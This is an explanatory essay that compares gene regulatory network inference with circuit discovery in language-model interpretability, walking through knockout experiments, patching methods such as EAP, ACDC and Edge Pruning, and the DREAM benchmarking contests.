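# What gene network inference teaches about finding circuits in neural networks

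## What are the two problems, and how closely do they match?

In gene network inference, biologists try to work out which genes in a cell control which others. In circuit discovery, a part of mechanistic interpretability (the study of what goes on inside artificial neural networks), researchers try to work out which parts of a trained network carry out a particular behaviour. Both groups rely on the same kind of experiment, in which they switch off one part of the system and see what changes elsewhere. The results are hard to interpret because effects spread from one part to another. If B changes after someone removes A, A may act on B directly or through something else.

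### Genes, regulators and the meaning of an edge

A gene is a stretch of DNA that carries the instructions for making a molecule, usually a protein. A cell expresses a gene when it copies the gene into RNA, which it then uses to build the protein. Biologists usually measure expression by counting the RNA copies. Some proteins, called transcription factors, bind DNA and raise or lower the expression of other genes. Each transcription factor is also the product of a gene, which other transcription factors may regulate, so the genes form a network.

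A gene regulatory network is a directed graph whose nodes are genes. An edge from gene A to gene B means that A's product directly changes how strongly the cell expresses B. This graph is one layer of a larger web of DNA, RNA, proteins and small molecules (Stock, Losert and colleagues, 2025, *Leveraging prior knowledge to infer gene regulatory networks from single-cell RNA-sequencing data*). Thale cress, a standard laboratory plant, has about 2,000 transcription factors and 28,000 genes (Yu, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence for Plant Gene Regulatory Networks*). That makes more than fifty million possible edges, and confirming just one experimentally can take years.

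Biologists do not always mean the same thing by an edge, and Yu distinguishes five meanings. The weakest is that the expression of two genes rises and falls together. A stronger one is that it still does so after accounting for other genes. An edge may also mean that the transcription factor binds to the DNA near its target, or that disturbing the regulator changes the target's expression. The strongest meaning is a causal mechanism, with a direction and a sign, that operates in a particular state of a particular cell. Expression data alone support only the two weakest meanings, while the catalogues that researchers use to score their methods mostly record binding. A poor score can therefore result from this mismatch as well as from a bad method.

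Knockouts help because many different wirings can produce the same correlations. Suppose three genes X, Y and Z rise and fall together. Markowetz and Spang (2007), in *Inferring cellular networks*, give three possible explanations: X regulates Y, which regulates Z; Y regulates both X and Z; or a hidden fourth gene regulates all three. We can tell these apart by disturbing Y. Only Z changes in the first case, both X and Z change in the second, and neither changes in the third.

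A knockout removes a gene's function entirely, and a knockdown reduces its expression. Perturb-seq, which dates from 2016, applies such changes to many genes across one pool of cells. Each cell receives a guide RNA, a short molecule that steers a CRISPR protein to a chosen gene. In the original design, as *High‐Content CRISPR Screening* describes it, each guide has a matching barcode, so researchers can read from the same cell which gene they targeted and how strongly the cell expresses all the others. Replogle, Saunders and colleagues (2022) applied the method at genome scale in *Mapping information-rich genotype-phenotype landscapes with genome-scale Perturb-seq*, targeting 9,866 genes in a leukaemia cell line. They kept more than 2.5 million cells from this screen and two smaller ones.

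### Components, ablation and circuits

A language model takes a text, cut into pieces called tokens, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Most such models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers. A layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the information at each position. Heads and MLPs all read from a shared running total, the residual stream, and add their results to it. Leaving out normalisation and bias terms, layer *i* does this:

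x_{i+1} = x_i + Σ_h Δ_h(x_i) + Δ_mlp(x_i^mid)

Here x_i is the stream that enters the layer, Δ_h is what head *h* adds, and x_i^mid is the stream after all the heads' additions.

Because everything goes into one sum, each component reads what every component in the earlier layers wrote. In the resulting computation graph, the nodes are the model's components and the edges are the connections along which they pass values. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule for drawing the edges. A head receives an edge from every component in the preceding layers, an MLP also receives edges from the heads in its own layer, and the output receives an edge from every other node.

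GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) counts about 32,000 edges in it. Counting each head's three inputs (query, key and value) separately gives 32,491 edges, while counting them as one input would give 11,611.

The standard example of a behaviour to explain is the indirect object identification (IOI) task from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small preferred the right name to the wrong one in 99.3% of over 100,000 such sentences. It could do this by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the one that is left. The question is whether it does anything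 like that.

To find out, researchers ablate a component or an edge, replacing its value with zero, an average, or its value on another input. Wang and colleagues found that using zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the usual average. They instead used averages over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, which removes the information about which name is correct but keeps the information that a name belongs there. Activation patching copies in the component's value on one chosen alternative input. Conmy and colleagues prefer this method, citing the argument that zeros and averages can push a model into states it would never reach by itself.

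A circuit is a subgraph of the computation graph that is said to carry out one behaviour. Its faithfulness is how well it reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. For the IOI task, Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 heads, which they grouped into seven classes. Some heads detect that a name has occurred before, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. The circuit is only 1.1% of the model when each head is counted separately at each position in the sentence. It met Wang and colleagues' simpler criteria but failed their hardest tests.

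### Total effects, direct effects and a common notation

The total effect of A on B is the whole change in B when someone changes A. The direct effect is the portion of that change that does not pass through other measured components. Suppose A feeds B with weight 2 and C with weight 1, and C feeds B with weight 3. Raising A by one unit raises B by 2 along the direct edge and by 1 × 3 through C, so the total effect is 5 and the direct effect is 2. To measure the direct effect alone, an experimenter has to hold C at its old value while changing A.

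More generally, if a matrix W holds all the direct effects in a linear system without feedback, the total effects are W + W² + W³ + …, with one term for each path length. Markowetz and Spang call the graph of observed knockout effects a disruption network. They note that it is easy to derive the disruption network from the causal network, but hard to do the reverse.

In simulated gene networks, most effects of a knockout are indirect. Aguirre, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Gene regulatory network structure informs the distribution of perturbation effects*, simulated knockouts in 1,920 artificial networks of 2,000 genes each. They counted every effect above a very low threshold, a change in expression of roughly 0.7%, and 98.5% of these effects travelled through intermediate genes. Knocking out a gene's direct regulator produced an effect above the threshold 77.3% of the time, compared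 with 21.5% for genes that didn't regulate it directly. Indirect effects were still the majority because pairs of genes without a direct connection vastly outnumber pairs with one. The share in a real cell may differ, depending on how closely the simulated networks resemble it.

The same definitions apply to neural networks. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) used direct and indirect effects to trace gender bias in language models through single neurons and attention heads. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) treats a transformer as a deterministic causal model. Researchers set a node to a new value, then let the change spread everywhere to measure the total effect, or only along the direct path to the output to measure the direct effect.

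Both problems then fit one template: a set of variables V, a set of permitted interventions, a readout, and a graph to recover.

| | Gene network inference | Circuit discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Variables V | Expression level x_i of each gene | Values that heads, MLPs or finer units compute |
| Permitted interventions | Knockout, do(x_j = 0), or a partial knockdown | Replacing the value of any node or edge |
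| Readout | RNA counts of the measured genes | Next-token probabilities, and any internal value |
| Graph to recover | The unknown edge set E of G = (V, E) | A subgraph C of the known graph G |

In gene network inference, the basic measurement is the change in gene *i*'s expression when gene *j* is knocked out, which Aguirre and colleagues write as log₂(x_i | do(x_j = 0)) − log₂(x_i). In circuit finding, Conmy and colleagues look for a small set C of the model's edges that can nearly reproduce the full model's output. They run the model on a sentence x, but give every edge outside C the value it had on another sentence x′. The resulting output, C(x, x′), should stay close to the full model's output, G(x). They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

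In both fields, an effect is "direct" only relative to the chosen list of variables. Wang and colleagues include influence that runs through MLPs in a head's direct effect on the output, because their nodes are attention heads. In a gene network, influence that runs through an unmeasured protein counts as direct for the same reason. This parallel follows from the definitions but does not appear in either literature.

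### Where the match breaks down

The largest difference is what the researcher knows at the start. A biologist begins with an incomplete list of edges, or none. Someone who opens GPT-2 small has all the edges and their weights, an advantage that the interpretability researcher Chris Olah stressed in the essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). But knowing that an edge exists is not very useful in a graph where nearly every component feeds every later one. Gene networks are sparse, with few genes directly regulating any given gene, and inference methods rely on this because they usually have far more genes than samples. Olah's later note, *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning [rough note]* (2021), compares the two kinds of network and reports some of the same small wiring patterns in both. Olah also warns there that many classic methods for studying such patterns assume very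 sparse graphs, so they do not transfer unchanged. Researchers can look for a sparse circuit in a dense network, but the architecture does not guarantee that one exists.

The two problems also differ in noise. Sequencing destroys a cell, so nobody can measure the same cell with and without a gene. Biologists instead compare groups of cells, using RNA counts with many gaps. Replogle and colleagues tested for any overall shift in expression and flagged 31.1% of the perturbations in their main screen, but also 1.9% of the control guides, which target no gene. A neural network, by contrast, gives the same activations for the same input every time, so a researcher can run one sentence with and without an ablation and attribute the entire difference to the ablation. The remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of sentences and replacement values, and repeating the same runs will not reduce it.

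Some variables in gene networks also go unmeasured. Cells do much of their regulation by modifying proteins, and RNA counts don't measure these changes. Markowetz and Spang give the example of silencing a kinase, an enzyme that switches other proteins on or off. RNA data don't show the proteins changing state, and may show only altered expression of genes further downstream. An inferred edge can therefore skip several real steps, or join two genes that merely share a hidden regulator. In a neural network, researchers can inspect every value, so a variable is missing only if they chose not to look at it.

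Feedback complicates cells further. In the leukaemia data, Aguirre and colleagues found an effect in 3.1% of ordered gene pairs, and in 2.4% of those pairs the effect ran both ways. If the effects are real, each such pair must lie on a loop in the network. Loops rule out methods that assume an acyclic graph, and they make the result of a knockout depend on when it is measured. Replogle and colleagues measured cells six to eight days after introducing the guides, which left ample time for the rest of the cell to respond. A forward pass, meaning one run of the model from input to output, has no loops. Values move from earlier layers to later ones, and never from a later position in the text to an earlier one. When a model generates a long text, its earlier words are fed back in as input, but each new word takes a new pass. Researchers can therefore work backwards from the output, one component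 at a time, and know that they will finish.

The interventions also differ in precision. Replogle and colleagues reduced their targets' expression by a median of 85.5% in the leukaemia line and 91.6% in a second line. About 7.5% of their perturbations also knocked down a neighbouring gene. In human T cells, which are harder to work with, *Genome-scale mapping of variant, enhancer and gene function* reports significant knockdown for 79% of guides. Markowetz and Spang distinguish ideal interventions, which fix a variable at a known value, from soft ones, which only push it in some direction. Even a perfect knockout cuts all of a gene's outgoing edges at once. Biologists can target a single edge by editing the stretch of DNA through which one regulator acts on one target, but this is slow and can't replace a genome-wide screen.

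Researchers can routinely alter a single edge in a transformer. Wang and colleagues' path patching changes what a head sends to one chosen destination without changing its other connections, which lets them measure a direct effect that a biologist would mostly have to infer. Removing a component is easier to interpret in biology, because a cell that lacks a gene's product is in a real state with an obvious meaning, whereas setting a head's output to zero is an arbitrary choice among many ways to remove it.

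Finally, everyone who studies GPT-2 small studies the same model, whereas cells vary. When Replogle and colleagues compared two screens of the leukaemia line, the effects of the same perturbation had a median correlation of 0.50. The median was only 0.23 between that line and the second one, which came from the retina. Donors may differ too, which is why *A genome-scale single-cell CRISPRi map of trans gene regulation* covers 34 stem cell lines from 26 people. An edge in a gene network therefore has to be stated for a particular cell type, just as a circuit has to be stated for a particular model and set of prompts.

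### Two different questions

The two fields therefore ask different questions. Biologists ask which edges exist, and for a given cell and a given meaning of "edge" there is a correct answer, even if it is hard to find. In circuit discovery, researchers already know the edges and ask which of them matter for one behaviour. The answer depends on the prompts, the replacement values and the score, and it need not be unique, as Chen and colleagues argue.

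Circuit researchers also have to choose which units to treat as the nodes of the network. Biologists have some choice too, but genes are an obvious place to start. Stock and colleagues, for example, describe networks whose nodes include the stretches of DNA where transcription factors bind. In a transformer, the nodes could be attention heads, single neurons, heads at particular positions, or features that a second network has learned to extract from the first. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) surveys these options and finds that each has drawbacks. They differ in how fine-grained they are and in whether they are part of the model itself or come from something trained on top of it.

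*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis to test. It draws its lessons from neuroscience, the more common comparison for this kind of work. The Transmitter's *Trading places*, for example, likens interpretability to connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring. Hu and colleagues also distinguish causal relevance from causal role. An ablation can show that the IOI task depends on a certain head, but not what the head does. Wang and colleagues had to run further tests to justify calling some heads "name movers". The tests showed that these heads attend to the correct name and copy whatever name they attend to.

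## How do the methods turn interventions into a network or a circuit?

Most algorithms in both fields follow one of three strategies. Some score every possible edge separately and keep the best ones. Others change the graph one edge at a time and check the fit after each change. The rest give every edge an adjustable weight and tune all the weights together. Biologists also predict each gene's expression from that of the other genes, a method with no close counterpart in circuit discovery. The papers that introduced these methods don't compare the two fields, so this comparison is based on how the algorithms work.

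### A three-part example

Suppose that A acts on B and C, and that B also acts on C. A is normally 1, B is twice A, and C is B plus half of A, so B is 2 and C is 2.5. A biologist who sets each gene to zero in turn would see these changes:

| Knockout | Change in A | Change in B | Change in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | | −2 | −2.5 |
| B | 0 | | −2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | |

The weakest edge, from A to C, has the largest number in the table because knocking out A removes both the 0.5 that A contributes to C directly and the 2 that reaches C through B.

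If the same three parts belonged to a neural network with C as its output, a researcher could set the value on a single edge to zero and rerun the network. Cutting either A→B or B→C would lower C by 2, while cutting A→C would lower it by only 0.5.

### Scoring knockouts and pruning indirect effects

The simplest gene method, Mean Difference, takes the average expression of gene *i* in cells where gene *j* is knocked out and subtracts its average in control cells. The size of the difference is the score for the edge *j* → *i*. Sprengel and Velten (2026), in *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, note that this method makes no assumption about the shape of the data or the absence of feedback loops. A close relative, the z-score, also allows for how much each gene varies anyway:

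z_ij = (x_i after knocking out j − μ_i) / σ_i

Here μ_i and σ_i are the usual mean and standard deviation of the gene's expression. A shift of 2 is notable in a gene whose expression hardly ever changes, but not in one whose expression often changes by 5. The calculation takes almost no computation, and nearly all the expense is in the knockouts.

With a cut-off of 1, Mean Difference correctly returns all three edges of the example. But it would also return A→C if that edge did not exist, because A's effect on C through B would still be 2. These scores estimate total effects, so building a network of direct effects requires a further step.

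One option is to delete any edge that a longer path could explain. Since A affects B and B affects C, this rule deletes A→C and leaves the chain A→B→C. That is a mistake in the example, where A→C is a real direct edge, and the sizes of the effects could reveal it. A one-unit change in A changes B by 2 and C by 2.5, and a one-unit change in B changes C by 1. The path through B therefore accounts for 2 × 1 = 2 of A's effect on C, which leaves 0.5 for the direct edge. This subtraction works only if effects are proportional and the measurements are precise.

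ARACNE, an older method, applies a similar rule to data without knockouts. It begins with mutual information, written I(A;B), which measures how much one gene's expression reveals about another's. If A influences C only through B, then A can't be more informative about C than either link in the chain:

I(A;C) ≤ min( I(A;B), I(B;C) )

ARACNE uses this rule, the data processing inequality, to decide which links are direct (Marbach, Costello and colleagues, 2012, *Wisdom of crowds for robust gene network inference*). It removes the weakest link from each triangle of linked genes, so it can also remove a weak direct link that runs alongside a strong indirect route.

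### Predicting each gene from the others

Regression offers another way to separate direct from indirect effects. If B already predicts C well, A adds little to the prediction and gets a low score. Huynh-Thu, Irrthum and colleagues (2010), in *Inferring Regulatory Networks from Expression Data Using Tree-Based Methods*, built GENIE3 on this idea. It splits the inference of a network of *p* genes into *p* separate prediction problems, one for each target gene. *dynGENIE3*, which extends the method to measurements over time, writes the assumption for gene *j* as:

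x_j = f_j(x_−j) + ε

Here x_−j is the expression of all the other genes and ε is random noise. GENIE3 also assumes that f_j depends only on the genes that regulate *j* directly.

To learn f_j, GENIE3 grows a large collection of decision trees. A tree divides the samples in two according to whether some gene's expression is above a cut-off, then divides each half again, and so on. A split is useful if the target's expression varies less within the two groups than it did before:

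gain = n·Var(S) − n₁·Var(S₁) − n₂·Var(S₂)

Here S is the set of *n* samples before the split, and S₁ and S₂ are the two groups after it. If the target's expression in four samples is 0, 0, 10 and 10, a split that separates the zeros from the tens has a gain of 4 × 25 = 100. The score for an edge from *i* to *j* is the total gain from all the splits on gene *i*. According to *Evaluating methods of inferring gene regulatory networks highlights their lack of performance*, the trees differ because each tree uses a random resample of the data and each split considers only a random subset of the genes, by default the square root of their number.

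GRNBoost2 also solves one prediction problem per gene, but it grows its trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors that the earlier ones left. TIGRESS replaces the trees with the Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty on the size of its coefficients:

minimise Σ_k ( x_j(k) − Σ_i β_i x_i(k) )² + λ Σ_i |β_i|

The first sum runs over the samples *k*. The penalty sets most of the coefficients β_i to exactly zero, so only a few regulators remain. The choice of regulators can be unstable when the expression levels of several genes rise and fall together, so TIGRESS repeats the regression on many resamples of the data. Marbach and colleagues describe it as selecting five transcription factors for each target in each resample. An edge scores highly if the regression selects it in many of the resamples.

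None of these methods requires a record of which gene the experimenter disturbed, which makes them widely usable but weak at inferring direction. In unperturbed cells from the example, A and B predict each other about equally well. GENIE3 or GRNBoost2 would therefore probably return edges in both directions between A and B and between B and C, with lower scores for edges between A and C. Sprengel and Velten found that GRNBoost2 tends to reverse edges. Allowing only known transcription factors as regulators removes C→B if C is not one, but it can't determine the direction between two transcription factors.

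### Scoring edges in a neural network

In a neural network, researchers can score a single edge by activation patching, running a clean prompt with that edge's value taken from a corrupted one. For the IOI task, the corrupted prompt might name a third person where the clean one repeats a name. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, write the edge's importance as:

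| L(x_clean | do(E = e_corr)) − L(x_clean) |

L is a score computed from the output, such as how much more strongly the model predicts the right name than the wrong one. The method is the neural-network equivalent of Mean Difference, applied to edges. It requires a forward pass for every edge, or over 32,000 passes per prompt in GPT-2 small.

Attribution patching, which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all these effects together. It treats L as a straight line around the clean value, so the effect of a change is the size of the change times the slope. Syed and colleagues applied it to every edge and called the result edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge from component *u* to component *v*, the formula is:

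score(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u)ᵀ ∇_v L

Here z_u and z′_u are the outputs of *u* on the clean and corrupted prompts, and ∇_v L is the gradient, or slope, of L with respect to the input of *v*. Computing the outputs takes two forward passes, and computing the gradients takes one backward pass, the same calculation that training uses. One backward pass is enough because a component's input is the sum of the earlier components' outputs, so every edge into *v* shares the same gradient.

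Biologists have no equivalent of the gradient, which gives the response to a tiny change in each component, for all components at once. They have to perturb genes to learn what each one does.

The example is linear, so EAP's scores match the exact effects: −2 for A→B, −2 for B→C and −0.5 for A→C. Keeping the top two edges gives the chain A→B→C. Real models are not linear. Syed and colleagues compared EAP's scores with exact patching on a small model that completes Python documentation and found a weak correlation (R² = 0.27). EAP overestimated some of the largest effects because the model's response flattened out as the activation moved from its clean value towards its corrupted one.

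EAP can also miss an effect completely. Suppose C in the example can't rise above 1.2. Its inputs add up to 2.5, so a small change in them doesn't change C. The slope is therefore zero, and EAP scores every edge at zero, even though cutting A→B or B→C would reduce C from 1.2 to 0.5. For the same reason, EAP can't use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model as the score L. That divergence is at its minimum before any change to the model, so its gradient there is always zero.

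Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, reduced this problem by averaging the slope over several points between the two prompts. Their method, EAP-IG, borrows a technique called integrated gradients:

score(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u)ᵀ · (1/m) Σ_{k=1..m} ∇_v L( z′ + (k/m)(z − z′) )

Here z and z′ are the numerical forms of the clean and corrupted prompts, and the model runs on *m* blends of the two. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5, so in theory the method takes five times as long as EAP. In the capped example, the slope is 1 at the first two of the five points and 0 at the other three, so the average is 0.4. EAP-IG gives scores of −0.8, −0.8 and −0.2; the true effects are −0.7, −0.7 and 0. The scores are still inexact, but they put the two important edges first.

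To get a circuit, researchers still have to select edges from the ranking. Syed and colleagues keep those with the largest absolute scores. Hanna and colleagues found that a greedy search gave more faithful circuits, and they then delete any component left without an incoming or outgoing edge. They use absolute scores because an edge that hurts performance is also part of how the model works. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that one team in this open contest used an approach similar to TIGRESS's resampling. The team computed EAP-IG scores on many resamples of the prompts and discarded edges whose scores were positive in some resamples and negative in others.

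### Correcting the gradient approximation

Two papers from 2026 try to repair the scores without going back to full patching. Both deal with individual components, such as attention heads and neurons, rather than edges. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, start from the next term in the approximation. If δ is the change in a component's activation, the error of attribution patching is:

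error = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how the slope changes. Earlier corrections accounted for the curvature of the patched component's own activation function. Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from the network downstream of the component, and that correcting for the component's own curvature made the estimates worse. A calculation called a Hessian-vector product gives the term they need without building the whole matrix. It takes two backward passes per head and prompt, while by their count attribution patching takes one.

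They measured the error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. On the IOI task in GPT-2, the correction reduced the error from 18.1% to 12.0%. Splitting the change in activation into five smaller steps, which took ten backward passes, reduced it to 3.0%. But on IOI in Pythia-410M, the change was too large for a single correction, which raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%, and five steps brought it down only to 18.0%. On factual questions in Llama-3.1-8B, even five steps only reduced the error from 53.2% to 48.7%.

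Zhang and Wang save computation by dividing the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate and correcting only the components where this ratio is high. On the IOI task in GPT-2, this gave 97% of the benefit with 28% of the computation. One of the heads with a high ratio detects repeated names. It ranks 7th by its true effect, but attribution patching ranked it 27th, and the correction moved it up to 12th. The correction relies on a smooth response, so a single step would not help in the capped example, where the slope and curvature are both zero at the clean value.

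In October 2026, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, took a more empirical approach called GUIDED-AP. They noticed that on any one prompt, the errors of many components lean in the same direction. Measuring a few components exactly therefore reveals roughly how far off the others are. If g_i is the cheap estimate for component *i* and Δ_i is its exact effect, the method works as follows:

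1. Rank the components by the size of g_i, divide the ranking into eight equal groups and draw a small pilot sample evenly from them.
2. Patch the pilot components exactly and compute their errors, Δ_i − g_i.
3. Spend the rest of the budget on exact measurements of the components with the largest estimates.
4. Add the median pilot error to every estimate that remains unmeasured.

The fair baseline is to use the same computing time to check only the largest estimates. With 256 exact measurements per layer of Gemma-2-9B, GUIDED-AP had a lower average error than this baseline on all three tasks, by 17% on IOI, 26% on factual completion and 20% on subject–verb agreement. Its error was 11–24% lower on Qwen3-14B and 14–18% lower on Qwen3-32B, where the 256 measurements covered only 1% of each layer's neurons. The pilot sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the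 median error from the components with the largest estimates, the shift made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

The time saved depends on how much accuracy a researcher needs. GUIDED-AP took 2.1 seconds per layer to bring the error on Gemma's IOI task below 1% of the total effect, while checking the largest estimates took 16.4 seconds. On subject–verb agreement, checking was faster, taking 0.4 seconds to GUIDED-AP's 1.25. On factual completion, GUIDED-AP missed the target, with an error of 1.2%.

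Zhang and colleagues also tried to learn each component's typical error from earlier prompts and correct for it on new ones. For factual completion, this reduced the error in the components' average effects by 75–79% in two Qwen models, without exact measurements on the new prompts. For IOI, the same correction increased the error by 52% in one of them, Qwen2.5-7B. Where the correction helped, they estimate that an analysis would need 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much computation as learning the errors took. They also caution that accurate scores for single components don't guarantee a faithful circuit, because components can interact.

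### Changing one edge at a time

Interactions are a reason to judge edges within a whole graph. GIES (greedy interventional equivalence search) does this for genes. It gives a candidate graph a higher score if it fits the data better and a lower one if it has more edges:

score(G) = log-likelihood of the data under G − ½ · log(n) · (number of parameters)

Here *n* is the number of cells. The method uses the knockouts by leaving a gene's expression out of the likelihood in cells where that gene was knocked out, since its regulators no longer control it there. GIES starts with no edges and repeatedly adds the edge that raises the score most, until no addition raises it. It then tries deleting and reversing edges. Strictly speaking, it moves between groups of graphs that are indistinguishable given the data. Knockouts can shrink those groups, but how far is a separate mathematical question.

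In the example, knocking out B changes C but not A, so the data fit A→B but not B→A. GIES would find A→B and B→C easily. With enough cells it would also find A→C, but with few cells the small improvement in fit might not outweigh the penalty for an extra edge. GIES can't represent feedback loops. It also assumes noise follows a bell curve, and Sprengel and Velten point out that this doesn't fit the many zeros in single-cell data. In their simulations of networks with a few highly connected genes, GIES failed to finish when the network had more than 80 genes.

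ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), the algorithm that Conmy and colleagues introduced, also changes one edge at a time, but it starts with the full graph and only deletes. It works backwards from the output. At each component, it goes through the incoming edges and replaces each one's value with its value on the corrupted prompt. If H is the current graph and H_new is the graph without the edge, ACDC deletes the edge for good when:

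D_KL(G ‖ H_new) − D_KL(G ‖ H) < τ

D_KL is the KL divergence from the full model G, and τ is a threshold that the researcher chooses. To run ACDC on the example, we can use the change in C instead of the divergence. With τ = 1, ACDC deletes A→C, since removing it changes C by 0.5, and keeps the other two edges, since removing either changes C by 2. With τ = 0.1, it keeps all three.

Conmy and colleagues also tried ACDC on a task in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. But ACDC never reconsiders a deletion, and in one experiment by Conmy and colleagues, the order in which it visited the edges changed the result. The threshold τ limits how much each deletion can increase the divergence, but it doesn't limit the total, so after 30,000 deletions the divergence could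 be as high as 30,000τ.

ACDC needs a separate forward pass for every edge, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes. The number of passes therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of components, not exponentially as Syed and colleagues say. Even so, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, consider ACDC to require too much computation for a model like CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.9 million edges.

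### Tuning all the edges together

The remaining methods replace the yes-or-no choice for each edge with a number that gradient descent can adjust. For genes, DCDI (differentiable causal discovery from interventional data) learns a probability for every possible edge, along with neural networks that predict each gene from its likely regulators. Like GIES, it leaves out a gene's own expression where the experimenter targeted that gene, and it penalises extra edges. It also has to prevent loops. If W is the matrix of edge probabilities for *d* genes, DCDI requires that:

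tr(e^W) − d = 0

The left-hand side adds up loops of every length, giving longer loops less weight, so it is zero only when the graph has no loops. On the three-gene example, DCDI should return the same graph as GIES. The tuning takes a lot of computation, and in Sprengel and Velten's tests DCDI could not handle more than 50 genes within 48 hours and 40 GB of graphics memory.

Bhaskar and colleagues' Edge Pruning does much the same for circuits, but it doesn't have to rule out loops, because a forward pass has none. Each edge from *j* to *i* gets a mask z_ji between 0 and 1, which blends the clean and corrupted values:

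y_i = f_i( Σ_j [ z_ji · y_j + (1 − z_ji) · ỹ_j ] )

Here y_j is the output of component *j* in the masked model and ỹ_j is its output on the corrupted prompt. Training leaves the model's weights fixed and adjusts the masks to keep the output close to the full model's, while a second loss term pushes the share of removed edges towards a target. To stop the masks from settling at values like 0.5, Edge Pruning adds random noise to them, stretches their range to run from −0.1 to 1.1, and clips anything below 0 or above 1. Most masks then end up at exactly 0 or 1, and a final cut-off sets the rest to 0 or 1.

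DiscoGP, from Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, rounds each mask to 0 or 1 during training but computes gradients as if it had not. It can also mask individual weights inside the components. Chen and colleagues set out the objective for edges, which combines three terms:

L = L_faith + λ_s · L_sparse + λ_c · L_complete

The first term rewards a circuit for giving the same answer as the full model, and the second penalises the number of edges. The third rewards chance-level performance by the rest of the model when the circuit is removed, so that the circuit can't leave out parts that can do the task.

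DiscoGP also sets removed edges to zero. Yu and colleagues reject the objection that zeros put a model in unrealistic states. They argue that values from a corrupted prompt still carry information about the original, so a circuit may appear to work only because the rest of the model contributes. Setting everything else to zero is a harder test of whether a circuit can do the task alone. A circuit that passes may still describe the model's normal behavior poorly, because training selected it to work under those unusual conditions.

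Tuning the edges together can give a different circuit from scoring them one by one. Suppose a researcher wants a one-edge circuit from the original, uncapped example. EAP would choose A→B or B→C, which tie for the highest score, but either edge alone leaves C at 0. The best single edge is A→C, which has the lowest score but keeps C at 0.5. Edge Pruning compares whole circuits, so it can find A→C, although gradient descent doesn't guarantee it. With two edges allowed, both methods should choose the chain A→B→C. DiscoGP might keep A→C as well, because that edge alone still produces some output after the chain is removed.

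Bhaskar and colleagues timed three of the methods on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, using one H100 graphics processor:

| Method | What it approximates | Passes through the model | Time for 200 prompts | Time for 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | A search over all subgraphs, by deleting one edge at a time | One forward pass per edge | 18,783 s | Not run |
| EAP | Each edge's patching effect, by a straight line | Two forward and one backward for all edges | 21 s | 12,260 s |
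| EAP-IG | The same effect, by an average of several slopes | About *m* times as many as EAP | Not timed | Not timed |
| Edge Pruning | Yes-or-no choices, by continuous masks | Forward and backward at every training step | 2,756 s | 3,042 s |
| DiscoGP | Yes-or-no choices, by rounded masks | Forward and backward at every step, for the circuit and for the rest of the model | Not timed | Not timed |

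Edge Pruning's running time hardly changes with dataset size because Bhaskar and colleagues fixed the number of training steps, so a larger dataset only meant repeating prompts less often. EAP is by far the fastest on small datasets, but its circuits were the least faithful in this test. Edge Pruning needs more memory because it stores every component's output separately instead of adding them into one running total. Bhaskar and colleagues used 32 H100 processors to run it on CodeLlama-13B.

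## What did the DREAM challenges find?

The inventors of a new method for inferring gene networks usually test it themselves, on data they have chosen. This makes it hard to tell a good method from one tuned to a single dataset. *Revealing strengths and weaknesses of methods for gene network inference* (Marbach, Prill and colleagues, 2010) estimated that the number of methods was doubling every two years. Most comparisons covered only a few methods, including some invented by the people doing the comparing. *Reproducible biomedical benchmarking in the cloud* describes the same problem across biomedical research and calls it the "self-assessment trap".

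DREAM (Dialogue on Reverse Engineering Assessment and Methods) is a series of blind contests that aims to avoid this trap. Its organisers presented the project in 2006 and ran the first contest in 2007, according to *Gene Expression Prediction by Soft Integration and the Elastic Net*. In *Towards a Rigorous Assessment of Systems Biology Models*, Prill, Marbach and colleagues (2010) say the inspiration was CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein shapes that other researchers have measured but not yet published. Gene networks have no similar supply of unpublished answers, because participants might recognise a well-studied network and no experiment reveals the complete wiring of an unknown one. For DREAM3, in 2008, the organisers therefore simulated networks whose wiring they knew.

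### How the organisers built and scored DREAM3

The organisers cut 15 small networks out of published maps of *E. coli*, a bacterium, and yeast. Five had 10 genes, five had 50 and five had 100. They then simulated the RNA level x_i and protein level y_i of each gene *i*:

dx_i/dt = m_i · f_i(y) − λ_i^RNA · x_i

dy_i/dt = r_i · x_i − λ_i^prot · y_i

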